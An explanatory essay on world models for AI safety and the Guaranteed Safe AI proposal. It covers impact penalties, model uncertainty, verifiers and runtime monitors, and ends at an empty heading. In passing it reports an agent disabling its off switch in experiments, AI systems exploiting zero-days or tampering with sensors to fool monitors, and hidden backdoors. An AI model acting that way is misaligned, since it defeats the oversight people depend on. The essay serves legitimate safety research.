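# World Models for AI Safety and the Difficulty of Modelling Many Domains at Once

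## What a world model must represent to predict an AI system's impact

A world model describes some part of the world and predicts what will follow from a given action in a given situation. People write some of these models by hand, as equations or computer code, and use machine learning to extract others from data. Control engineers used such models before the term existed, choosing a machine's inputs with equations that describe how it responds to them. In AI safety, a world model describes how an AI system's actions change its surroundings, so that people can estimate or bound the probability that those actions cause harm.

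A world model used to predict an AI system's impact can stay small as long as the system does one job in one place. But a system that writes software, orders laboratory supplies and advises patients affects several domains at once, so the model has to cover each domain and how effects in one spill over into another.

### The parts of the model

For example, an AI system might control the drain of a rainwater tank on a slope above a house. The tank holds ten units of water, and any excess runs into the cellar. Every hour, the system either opens the drain, which releases two units, or keeps it closed. Then there is no rain (probability 0.7), a shower that adds one unit (0.2), or a downpour that adds three (0.1).

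The state is the set of facts the model tracks at one moment, here the water level. The actions are draining and holding. The transition model is the rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, usually written $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. From level 8, holding leads to level 8 with probability 0.7, to level 9 with probability 0.2, and to a flood with probability 0.1, because a downpour adds 3 and brings the level to 11. Draining first lowers the level to 6, so even a downpour then raises it only to 9. To predict further ahead, we feed the model's predictions back into it, which produces a sequence of predicted states called a rollout. Holding for two hours from level 8 floods the cellar with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

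The system can see only a gauge, not the level itself, so a full model also needs a rule for what the gauge shows in each state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the standard way to combine this rule with the transition model, which is to alternate prediction with correction. Suppose the level was certainly 7 an hour ago and the system held. The transition model predicts level 7 with probability 0.7, level 8 with 0.2 and level 10 with 0.1. The gauge is right half the time and otherwise errs by one unit, equally often up and down, and it now reads 8. Bayes' rule multiplies each level's predicted probability by the probability of a reading of 8 at that level: 0.7 × 0.25 for level 7, 0.2 × 0.5 for level 8, and zero for level 10. After rescaling, the probability that the level is 7 is 0.64, even though the gauge reads 8. The probability of a flood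 if the system holds for another hour is 0.036, compared with 0.1 if the reading is taken as the true level.

As Zhu points out, a world model needs to represent only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. For safety work, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) ties the level of detail to the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable and how probable the unacceptable ones may be. The tank model can express "the cellar stays dry" but not "nobody is in the cellar when it floods". Expressing the second requirement means adding people to the state and a transition model for when they go down to the cellar, which is much harder to model than rain.

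### One term for several jobs

The literature uses "world model" loosely. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to video generation. The term used to mean a tool for planning and for learning from imagined experience, but it now often refers to software that generates plausible video of possible futures. Authors then judge the same model "visually in one paragraph and functionally in the next".

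*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) sorts models by who uses their predictions. An agent can use a model to plan. Before each choice, the tank controller would simulate draining and holding and compare the results. A model can also be a simulator for training a policy (the rule that picks the actions) before deployment. The policy can retain errors it learned from the simulator even if it never uses the simulator again. SafeDreamer, which *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes, combines both uses. It plans and learns inside imagined trajectories and treats a safety cost as an explicit constraint. A model can also be used outside the system to evaluate it. In an example from the same survey, the Gemini Robotics team evaluated its robot policies inside a simulator built on the video model Veo.

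For safety claims, the most important use of a world model is evaluating an AI system, and success at other uses does not show that a model can do this well. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats training and evaluation as two applications of one simulator. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that a model's ability to generate training data, drive a robot, host its practice or estimate its returns does not show that the model can reliably tell whether a policy would complete a task under realistic conditions. This caution seems justified, because a planner searches for actions that score well in its model. If a flaw in the model makes a bad action look good, the search will tend to find that action, and an evaluator with the same flaw will approve it. *Towards Safe World Models* argues that the value of evidence from such evaluations depends on the evaluator being sufficiently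 independent of the system it judges, and on the simulated situations covering those in which the system will operate.

### Claims about outputs and claims about outcomes

Some safety claims need no world model. "The controller never keeps the drain open for more than two hours running" is a claim about the controller's outputs, so an engineer can check it against the program for every possible sequence of gauge readings without knowing anything about rain. "The cellar floods in fewer than one month in a thousand" is a claim about what happens after the controller acts. It also depends on the weather, the valve and the slope, so examining the controller alone can't establish it. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish between these input-output and input-outcome relations in their case for Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to check AI systems against a model of their effects.

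Counting floods for a few years gives evidence about outcomes, but using those counts to predict the next year's floods requires a belief that the next year will be similar. That belief is itself a small, unwritten world model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without trouble. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the record no longer supports the conclusion that the car is safe.

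The model must also predict the results of interventions, which requires more than summarising past patterns. Suppose a caretaker used to open the drain whenever the forecast was bad. Draining and flooding would be correlated in the records, and a model that had learned only this correlation would predict more floods after draining. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the same point about road traffic. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility accompanies collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility itself deteriorates.

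### Putting a number on impact

The simplest measure of impact is the probability of a harmful outcome, which is 0.1 for holding at level 8 for one hour and 0.19 for two hours. This measure suits cases in which people can name the harm in advance and agree on a limit for it. It doesn't account for responsibility, since a flood counts the same whether the AI system or a storm caused it.

A second measure compares the outcome with a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing or taken some other action the analyst specifies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from a common definition in philosophy, that a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. It then measures harm as the expected gain in her utility had the system taken a default decision instead. If the default is to hold,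 draining at level 8 has a good effect because it cuts the flood risk from 0.1 to zero. Holding has no effect by this measure, even as the cellar fills, because it is being compared with itself.

Whether that verdict is fair depends on something the formula leaves open. If nobody ever tended the tank, it is fair. If a caretaker did the job well until the AI system replaced him, then the world without the system is one with a drained tank and a dry cellar, and holding costs the household a risk of 0.1. "The system does nothing" and "nobody installed the system" are different baselines. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, choose the latter and give the world without the agent a transition rule of its own. The baseline value is the expected value of the course of events under that rule:

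$$V^{\emptyset} = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*_\gamma(H^{\emptyset})\right]$$

Here $H^{\emptyset}$ is the sequence of states without the agent, and $r^*_\gamma$ adds up how good those states are by the designer's true preferences, with later states counting for less. An agent whose performance falls below this value has done damage, though the damage may be minor, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure degrees of damage, Marklund and colleagues add a lower reference point, the "orthogonal value", which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. How catastrophic the damage is depends on how far the agent has moved things from the first value towards the second, and so on how much it has undone of what people had built up.

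Software offers more natural baselines than the slope and cellar examples do. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) pairs each risky action with a safe default, such as "save draft" for "send email" or a simulated trade for "execute trade". A contract fixes the pairs in advance, so an operator cannot see the price first and then choose the default that makes the action look harmless.

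### Loss of options

Emptying the tank in a dry month floods nobody. It may matter a great deal if the house catches fire. To catch such effects without listing every possible harm, some researchers measure how far an action narrows what remains possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$ and average the loss over all states $s$ in the set $S$:

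$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

$R(x; y)$ expresses how reachable $y$ is from $x$. In its simplest version, which ignores delay, it is 1 for a state that the agent can certainly reach and 0 for one that it cannot. Without rain, the tank can get from level 8 to levels 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. After one hour of draining, it can no longer reach level 8, one of eleven possible levels, so the relative reachability penalty is 1/11, or 0.09. After four hours it can reach only level 0, and the penalty is 4/11, or 0.36. An older penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so it gives the maximum of 1 in both cases and treats a little draining as being as bad as a lot. This flaw affected agents' behaviour in a small grid world. Agents under the older penalty took the short route to their goal and pushed a box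 into a corner from which they could never retrieve it, while agents under relative reachability took the longer route and left the box movable.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the reachability of states with the attainability of goals. For a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary goals, let $V_r(s)$ be the most that an agent starting from $s$ could achieve on goal $r$. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the measure is

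$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\right|$$

Suppose the fire brigade needs four units in the tank and a repair crew needs it empty. Each goal is worth 1 if achieved immediately and loses ten per cent of its remaining value for each hour of waiting. At level 8, the brigade's goal is worth 1 and the crew's is worth 0.66, since emptying the tank takes four hours. At level 2, they are worth 0 and 0.9. Moving from level 8 to level 2 therefore changes the values by 1 and 0.24, a mean of 0.62. The crew's gain counts as impact just as the brigade's loss does. Turner and colleagues defend this with the case of an agent that faces shutdown. Disabling its off switch would make the agent better able to achieve nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

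Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, and in their grid worlds as few as five were enough to keep an agent from causing side effects that nobody had described to it. They take this as a sign that the ability to reach one goal tends to go with the ability to reach others. The result is encouraging, but the worlds were very small. Both measures track what the agent itself could still bring about, which is only a rough proxy for other people's options. If the AI system could refill the tank and the fire brigade could not, relative reachability would show no loss.

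The choice of baseline also causes problems here. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents under either of the newer penalties took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible and they were penalized for any irreversible change, whoever caused it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the agent leaves the sushi alone, but another fault appears. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase was broken in the baseline. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that same step removes both faults but introduces a less serious one. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so under this baseline hardly anything else an AI driver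 might do, such as spilling the coffee, counts as a side effect.

Most of the agents in these experiments used a world model to compute their penalties. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to work out what inaction would have led to. They concede that the exact form of their measure is intractable beyond grid worlds, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. An agent can also learn a penalty without a model, and Turner and colleagues tested one that learned the attainable-utility penalty by trial and error. But that version compares action and inaction only one step ahead, so it can undercount later consequences. In one test the agent disabled its off switch because the effect still looked small after a single step. Turner and colleagues suggest computing rollouts to fix this, which requires a model.

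### Uncertainty about the model

The tank example has so far used one transition model with known probabilities. Suppose the owners now fit a wider drain that can handle any downpour, and the remaining danger is a neighbour's pond further up the slope. Three models of the pond's earth bank give different probabilities that the cellar will flood in the coming month, and the household will accept a probability of at most 0.001.

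| Model of the bank | Probability of a flood | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.000090 |
| Seeping | 0.0005 | 0.09 | 0.000045 |
| Close to collapse | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.000200 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.000335 |

People express Bayesian uncertainty as probabilities over the possible models, so they can average the models' results, weighted by those probabilities. The average here is 0.000335, so the tank passes easily. But the least likely model contributes 60 per cent of that figure, so the result depends on how much weight that model gets. If its weight rose from 1 per cent to about 4.4 per cent, with the other two kept in proportion, the tank would fail.

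Giving the third model a weight of 1 per cent is reasonable if surveyors have inspected hundreds of similar banks and found one in a hundred close to collapse. If nobody has looked at the bank, and the neighbour digs in it when he pleases, there is little evidence for any single number. This is Knightian uncertainty, in which people can justify only a set of possibilities or a range of probabilities. The strict response is to require that the limit hold under every model in the set, and the third model, at twenty times the limit, fails. A milder response is to use a range of weights. If the third model's weight is anywhere from 0.5 to 5 per cent, the average runs from 0.00024 to 0.00113. The limit lies within that range, so a visit to the bank would be worth the household's trouble.

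Both approaches require judgment. Averaging across models can make a real danger look negligible. Taking the worst case makes the result depend on the most alarming model in the set, so someone has to decide which models to include. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for both approaches. In their formal definition, a world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and the set may contain just one. They recommend the set-valued form, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, particularly for modelling people. The model lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier (the procedure that checks the system against the specification) must confirm that the specification holds for every possibility listed.

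If a model gives probabilities, they should be calibrated. Of the hours to which it assigns a 10 per cent flood risk, about one in ten should end in a flood. A few hundred hours of records are enough for a fair test of risks that size. For the small risks that safety limits concern, the test is impractical, because supporting a monthly probability of 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 months, or 2,500 years, without a flood. People can instead pool records from many tanks, or test the parts of the model that deal with common events and use them to estimate the risk of a rare combination. Either way, the estimate depends partly on the model's structure and has not been confirmed by counting floods.

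A model's calibration also holds only for the conditions in which someone checked it, which are called its domain of validity. A distribution shift occurs when the model is used in situations that differ from those conditions. For example, forecasts based on rain records from a dry decade may be well calibrated until the climate turns wet. Zou describes an autonomous vehicle that engineers have validated under certain assumptions about visibility and sensors. After deployment, the vehicle must keep determining whether those assumptions still hold and what it means for safety if they don't. AI systems make this harder by changing the situations in which they act. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that we should assume distribution shift will occur where powerful AI is in use.

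### Small errors over many steps

A model that is nearly always right can still give a weak guarantee over a long period. Dalrymple and colleagues put the point in a short calculation. Let the model be wrong with probability at most $e$ at each step, and let a proof show that the policy meets its specification for $n$ steps if the model is right. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

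$$(1-e)^n$$

For $e = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this comes to about 0.37. If each step is an hour, a tank model that is right 999 times in a thousand supports a guarantee of only 37 per cent over six weeks. A 99 per cent guarantee over the same period would require an $e$ of about one in a hundred thousand.

The figure is a lower bound, and the true probability of safety may be much higher, because most errors in a rain forecast do not cause a flood. The bound can also be lower than the product formula suggests. That formula is valid if $e$ limits the chance of an error at each step given that the earlier steps had no errors. If we know only that each step, taken separately, goes wrong with probability at most $e$, errors at different steps might never occur in the same run, and the guarantee falls to $1 - ne$, which is zero here.

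### Sound abstraction and its price

One way to keep a proof valid without an exact model is to use a sound abstraction, a simpler model that allows every behaviour the detailed system can show and may allow others. If no behaviour of the simpler model breaks the specification, then no behaviour of the detailed system does. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for soundness formally, with a relation that links each detailed state to its abstract counterparts. Any abstract state reachable by taking a step in the detailed system and then simplifying must also be reachable by simplifying first and then taking a step in the simpler model.

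The abstract model of the tank groups the eleven levels into three bands: low (0 to 4), middle (5 to 8) and high (9 and 10). It records only the band. Holding in the middle band can lead to a flood, because the level might be 8 and a downpour might follow. A verifier that must rule out every possible flood therefore has to forbid holding throughout that band.

At level 5 the ban is unnecessary, because a downpour would raise the tank only to 8, well short of the rim. The system still has to drain the tank, and it pours away water that the fire brigade might have wanted. To be sound, the verifier must never approve an unsafe action, and as a result it rejects some safe ones. If the model has many spurious behaviours, the verifier can reject so many actions that the AI system has nothing useful left to do. It can also push the system into a harm that the specification did not mention, such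 as the loss of the brigade's water.

Narrower bands allow some of the rejected actions again. With a boundary between 7 and 8, holding at level 5 becomes acceptable, since even level 7 survives a downpour. But each extra band adds a state to check, and coarse bands were useful because they left few states. The abstraction is also sound only relative to the detailed description it was built from. If that description leaves out the neighbour's pond, the three bands leave it out too, and the proof holds only for a slope without a pond.

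## Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to check AI systems against a model of their effects

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of approaches that seventeen researchers set out in a 2024 position paper. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse, of Oxford University, led the drafting. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to have to show that their systems are safe before anyone uses them, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must.

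They argue that testing alone cannot meet this standard. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that testers have almost no chance of finding unless they know what triggers it. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

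### The definition

In Guaranteed Safe AI, a safety specification, a world model and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system. The specification should state how much risk society will accept, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few. The verifier must show how well the system meets the specification according to the world model, with a proof, a bound on a probability or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases. The AI system can remain a black box, because the guarantee depends only on checking what it does.

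An appendix to the paper states this formally. Let $A$ be the possible actions, $S$ the states of the world and $O$ the observations. $\Delta(X)$ stands for the probability distributions over a set $X$, and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ for its subsets. The four parts of the system are then

$$\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A) \qquad m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

$$\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1] \qquad V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$$

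The policy $\pi$ gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything the system has observed and done so far. As before, the world model $m$ returns a set of distributions over the next observation and state. The specification $\psi$ gives a score between 0 and 1 to any policy in $\Pi$ under any model in $M$. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes that score or a range that should contain it, and the system qualifies if the result lies within a permissible set.

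Suppose the rainwater tank has its original narrow drain, the water is at level 8, and a plan's score is the probability that the cellar stays dry for three hours. A plan is permissible if it scores at least 0.99. The system proposes to hold in the first hour. Scoring that action requires an assumption about what follows, so suppose the system will drain in the other two hours. The world model gives a 0.1 chance of a flood in the first hour and a 0.2 chance that a shower raises the level to 9. From level 9, two downpours in a row would flood the cellar despite the draining, which adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 to the chance of a flood. The score is 0.898, and the verifier rejects the plan. If the system drains in all three hours, only three downpours in a row can cause a flood, so the score is 0.999 and the plan passes. A verifier that checked only the first hour would have given draining a perfect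 score.

In a model this small, the verifier can add up the probabilities of every path. In a larger one, it may have to start with a range, such as 0.97 to 1, and narrow it with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing at levels 1 and 2. They hold that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can work out how many of the possibilities it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the model. Proofs of such bounds are hard to find but easy to check, and the checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system search for the proof, and would need to trust only the checker.

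The formal definition does not require $m$ to resemble the real world. If the tank model left out rain, every policy would get a perfect score. Only the informal definition requires the model to cover all relevant effects, and most of the dispute about the proposal is over whether anyone can meet that requirement.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column below lists what a developer could then claim.

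| Level | World model | Claim that it would support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | The system behaved acceptably when we tried it |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Harm was rare in the simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature | Harm is improbable across the explanations that fit the data |
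| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | Harm is improbable if these written assumptions hold |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Physics keeps the risk below this limit, given the starting conditions |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | This property holds whatever the world is like |

Level 5 gives the strongest guarantee, but very few useful statements can be guaranteed at that level. It can cover claims about outputs alone, such as the two-hour limit on keeping the drain open, but not the claim that the cellar stays dry, because in some possible world a dam bursts further up the slope.

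The step from level 1 to level 2 is meant to deal with false confidence, since a single neural network can be confident but wrong in unfamiliar situations. Skalse gives the example of an agent that was trained to collect coins but learned to go to the right instead. A level 2 learner keeps many theories and weights each by how well it fits the data. The verifier can then account for any disagreement among the remaining theories about an action. Computing the weights exactly is usually intractable, so proposals of this type, including Bengio's, rely on approximations that should improve with more computing. A critic on the web forum LessWrong doubts that this helps, because many of the theories will contain the same mistake if they come from the same starting assumptions as ordinary neural networks. Skalse agrees that such a learner would behave much like a large collection of separately trained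 networks, though he thinks it might need less computing or be easier to prove things about. Level 2 therefore protects against surprises only if a roughly correct theory gets substantial weight.

At level 3, experts can read each assumption and object to it. This works less well for models of people than for models of machines because, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

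For level 4, they argue that current physics is accurate enough wherever today's AI systems operate, since quantum gravity, for instance, doesn't affect them. Modellers would build in layers, treating a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms, and would need a proof for each simplification. This would take an immense amount of computation. Physical laws are also not enough. Whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so modellers would have to get them from observation, which is uncertain.

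The ranking is inconsistent in placing models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. A hand-written model is still a model, so it can't be at level 5 as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, and it reaches level 4 only if someone proves that it is a sound abstraction of physics. Without that proof, even an excellent set of equations for an aircraft belongs at level 3. One system can also mix levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. A guarantee about what happens to those people is then no more reliable than the weaker model.

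### From code to DNA to the climate

The paper sketches eight applications, each with its own specification and world model. One is a system that screens DNA and similar sequences before a laboratory makes them. It should reject any sequence that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept those that could benefit human health. Its world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". For each sequence, the system must show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

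Suppose the limit is one in a million. The model has to predict what the sequence would produce in a cell, what the product would do in a body, and whether it could spread from one person to another. If a customer orders the gene for human insulin, decades of evidence support a very low figure, and the verifier approves the order. If the sequence is unlike any that biologists have studied, a model that represents its uncertainty accurately might return a range from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The verifier must use the top of the range, so it refuses the order. But laboratories that develop medicines need unfamiliar sequences, so a screen that refuses them all does not meet the part of the specification that concerns benefits.

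The specification also covers what people *could* do with a product, which depends on what the buyer already has and does next. A model of molecules doesn't include buyers. If the modellers add buyers and allow for every buyer doing the worst thing possible, the system will refuse even more orders. If they assume buyers are honest, the guarantee no longer covers the cases people worry about most.

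Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more modest device that avoids nearly all of this, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine compares each order with a fixed list, engineers can prove without a model of disease that it never makes anything that matches it. Choosing what goes on the list takes biological judgment, and the proof doesn't cover pathogens missing from it.

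Code translation needs a much smaller world model than open-ended screening. An AI system translates a program from one language to another, such as from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model consists only of the constraints on the program's inputs and a threat model, which lists what an attacker can and cannot do, because the verifier can read everything else in the two programs. In 2024 researchers had solved only simple instances of the problem, such as programs without side effects, because the two versions can differ greatly in structure and the specification may be incomplete. The world model can also be wrong. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

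Stabilising the climate is at the other extreme. The AI system proposes geoengineering schemes and must show that they will steady the climate without damaging ecosystems. The paper describes the world model as complex climate dynamics under various interventions. By the paper's own criterion, the model must also include ecosystems, because the specification mentions them. It probably has to include governments and farmers too, since their reactions to a deliberately altered climate would change the result. Nobody can try a scheme a few hundred times to check whether the model is calibrated, and a mistake might take decades to show.

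A system needs a larger world model when more of the world lies between its output and the outcome in its specification. The translator's model has to cover little more than a computer and an attacker, while the climate system's has to cover most of the planet.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A proof made before deployment relies on the model staying accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring for signs that the model is inaccurate and disabling the AI system if any appear. In the tank model, the water can rise by at most three units an hour, so a rise of four in one hour would refute it. Four downpours in a row are possible under the model but have a probability of only 0.0001, so a monitor could reasonably treat them as a warning.

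Switching the system off can be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car on a motorway. The design therefore includes a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In the paper's example of an autonomous vehicle, the backup has its own smaller specification, perhaps only to stop without hitting anyone, and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the road. Monitors check whether the vehicle is still in the conditions its main model describes, and they should hand control to the backup before the vehicle leaves those conditions.

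Developers can also grant permission for a limited time and require a new verification before the system continues. Each proof is then easier because it covers a shorter period. The tank model that errs with probability at most 0.001 at each hourly step supported a guarantee of about 37 per cent over 1,000 hours, but it supports one of about 97.6 per cent over a single day. If the daily guarantee is simply renewed for 1,000 hours, the daily figures multiply to about 37 per cent again. Renewal improves on this only if each new verification uses the monitor's observations to correct the model.

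Monitoring works best when a wrong prediction shows up early and does little damage by itself. If a driving model misjudges the grip of a wet road, the error can show up at the first gentle bend. But if the DNA screen wrongly approves a sequence, the first sign of the error may be a sick patient, and no backup can recall what has already left the laboratory. Monitoring is also limited to what the sensors measure, so an AI system that could influence the sensors could keep a false model looking accurate.

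### Missing rules and missing data

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules that a verifier could use. He adds that even with such rules, people would lack accurate data about the initial state of a particular body or city.

Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, disputes the first half of this. He argues that the known laws of particle physics and gravity describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models backed by experiments. Researchers are already rewriting some of these models in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Two other participants in the discussion debated his claim using the example of freezing water. One argued that scientists predict such behaviour with approximations suited to one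 application at a time, filling the gaps with measurements, rather than deriving it from the fundamental laws. The other held that physicists know what each approximation leaves out, and that a computer of unlimited power could calculate the freezing point from the fundamental laws, but he added that he probably agreed about formal verification. That seems right, because a verifier has to work with models people can actually compute, and complete laws don't help if nobody can derive the relevant behaviour from them. On initial data, Dalrymple and colleagues concede Dickson's point in their remark about toxic molecules. They would treat the missing facts as uncertainty within the model, which avoids overstating the guarantee but makes it weaker.

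Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can choose what they have to verify. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, but this doesn't matter if people write only programs that come with proofs. Likewise, engineers can design chips, locks and networks so that their safety properties are easy to prove. This works for things people design, but not for patients, ecosystems or markets, where Dickson's objection is strongest. Omohundro says he aims to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. When another participant pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight, he agreed that the problem could be huge and said he did not yet understand it well.

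### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the paper, objects that the proposal moves the problem into the world model. People who didn't know how to show that an AI system is safe now have to show that the world model is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Testing also relies on such beliefs, as the flood counts did, but leaves them unstated. A regulator can read explicit assumptions, dispute them and ask for evidence. This reply rebuts critics who reject Guaranteed Safe AI because its assumptions might be false, but who would rely on testing instead. It doesn't show that the assumptions are true, or that people can write them down in enough detail for a verifier to use. A tester can assume in one sentence that next year's traffic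 will resemble this year's, but a verifier needs a model of what the drivers might do.

The paper also argues that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. That may be true, but an accurate model is of little use for safety if it exists only inside the dangerous system, in a form nobody can read.

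A better defence is that the new problem can be smaller than the old one. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Skalse imagines developers who want to be sure nobody can beat their chess program within a certain number of moves. They could ask people to play against it and retrain it after each loss, but the players might overlook a winning strategy. Alternatively, they could train a second network to predict the effect of each move, measure how often it errs, and prove that, if its predictions are correct, the program cannot lose within that number of moves. If the network made no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 0.1 per cent. A low average error rate is only partly reassuring, because the chess program chooses which positions arise and may steer towards the ones that the network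 gets wrong. Skalse acknowledges this danger and adds that the developers could compare the network's predictions with the real board during play and stop at the first discrepancy.

Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the problem has moved to modelling the environment. This helps in chess, where the environment is far simpler than the player. It may not help with a system that advises people, because modelling those people could be as hard as modelling the system.

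### How capable the model must be

The most damaging objection began with an example from Fabien, a commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains an earlier plan of Dalrymple's. Fabien asked for a screen that always shows which Python program is running on his computer. An AI system might submit code that exploits a zero-day (a flaw that the people who could fix it don't yet know about) and tampers with the display. Fabien asked whether the world model must therefore contain every zero-day, or whether engineers must verify all the hardware and software. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, he added, that would count against Dalrymple's belief that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

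The LessWrong critic who doubted the value of level 2 turns this into a general argument. The critic argues that making the model more cautious doesn't help, because a model that cannot distinguish an exploit from harmless code has to classify all code as dangerous, and then the AI system can never run any. To distinguish them, the model probably needs to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system it checks. The critic adds that limiting the model to the variables in the specification doesn't help either, because almost anything in the world might influence those variables.

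Skalse replies that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, and only for the outputs the AI system may produce. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without modelling the people who use it, and engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Similarly, one might prove that an AI system will never copy itself to an external computer. The critic accepts such cases but points out that conventional tools can already check them. The proposal needs cases that those tools can't check but that don't require a model as capable as the AI system. Skalse gives the example of a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Such a model could check the drugs an AI system designs even if the system knew a great deal that the model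 leaves out.

Skalse's reply refutes the claim that the model must always match the AI system, because his body model would need to cover one subject in depth and could ignore the rest. But nobody had built such a model when he wrote, so the example shows only what might be possible. His reply is weakest in the case that started the argument, where the AI system outputs unrestricted code and the world contains other people's software. Showing that one program won't exploit a flaw is easier than showing that a computer has no flaws, but the verifier still has to be able to recognise an exploit.

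Designing for verification helps only partly here. Developers could require the AI system to write programs in a restricted language and attach a proof of what each one does. One sceptic of Omohundro's approach describes a program that sends a distant database server ordinary requests that together trigger an unknown bug. A proof about the program would cover every request it sends, but to rule out the damage, it would also have to cover the server and every other system the program might reach. The sceptic expects synthetic DNA to be harder still, because the verifier can't simulate its effects exactly, as it could with another computer.

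One remaining response is to restrict what the AI system may do until a manageable model is enough. Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, favours this approach. He thinks general-purpose chatbots at or above human level probably can't be safe unless they share human values in an ambitious sense, and Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't try to achieve that. But he argues that enormous economic growth doesn't require the public to talk to such systems directly. People could agree on goals in advance, and the system would influence their minds only by achieving those goals. Joe Collman, who would like to see more work in this direction, objects that this amounts to promising that "the malicious superintelligence can only manipulate your mind indirectly", which falls short of what he expects from something with "guaranteed safe" in its name. Collman seems right about the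 guarantee, since bounding the indirect influence would require the model of human behaviour that the restriction was meant to avoid. The restriction is still worth having, because a system has far fewer ways to manipulate people through a bridge design than through a conversation.

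## A hand-built model for aircraft collision avoidance

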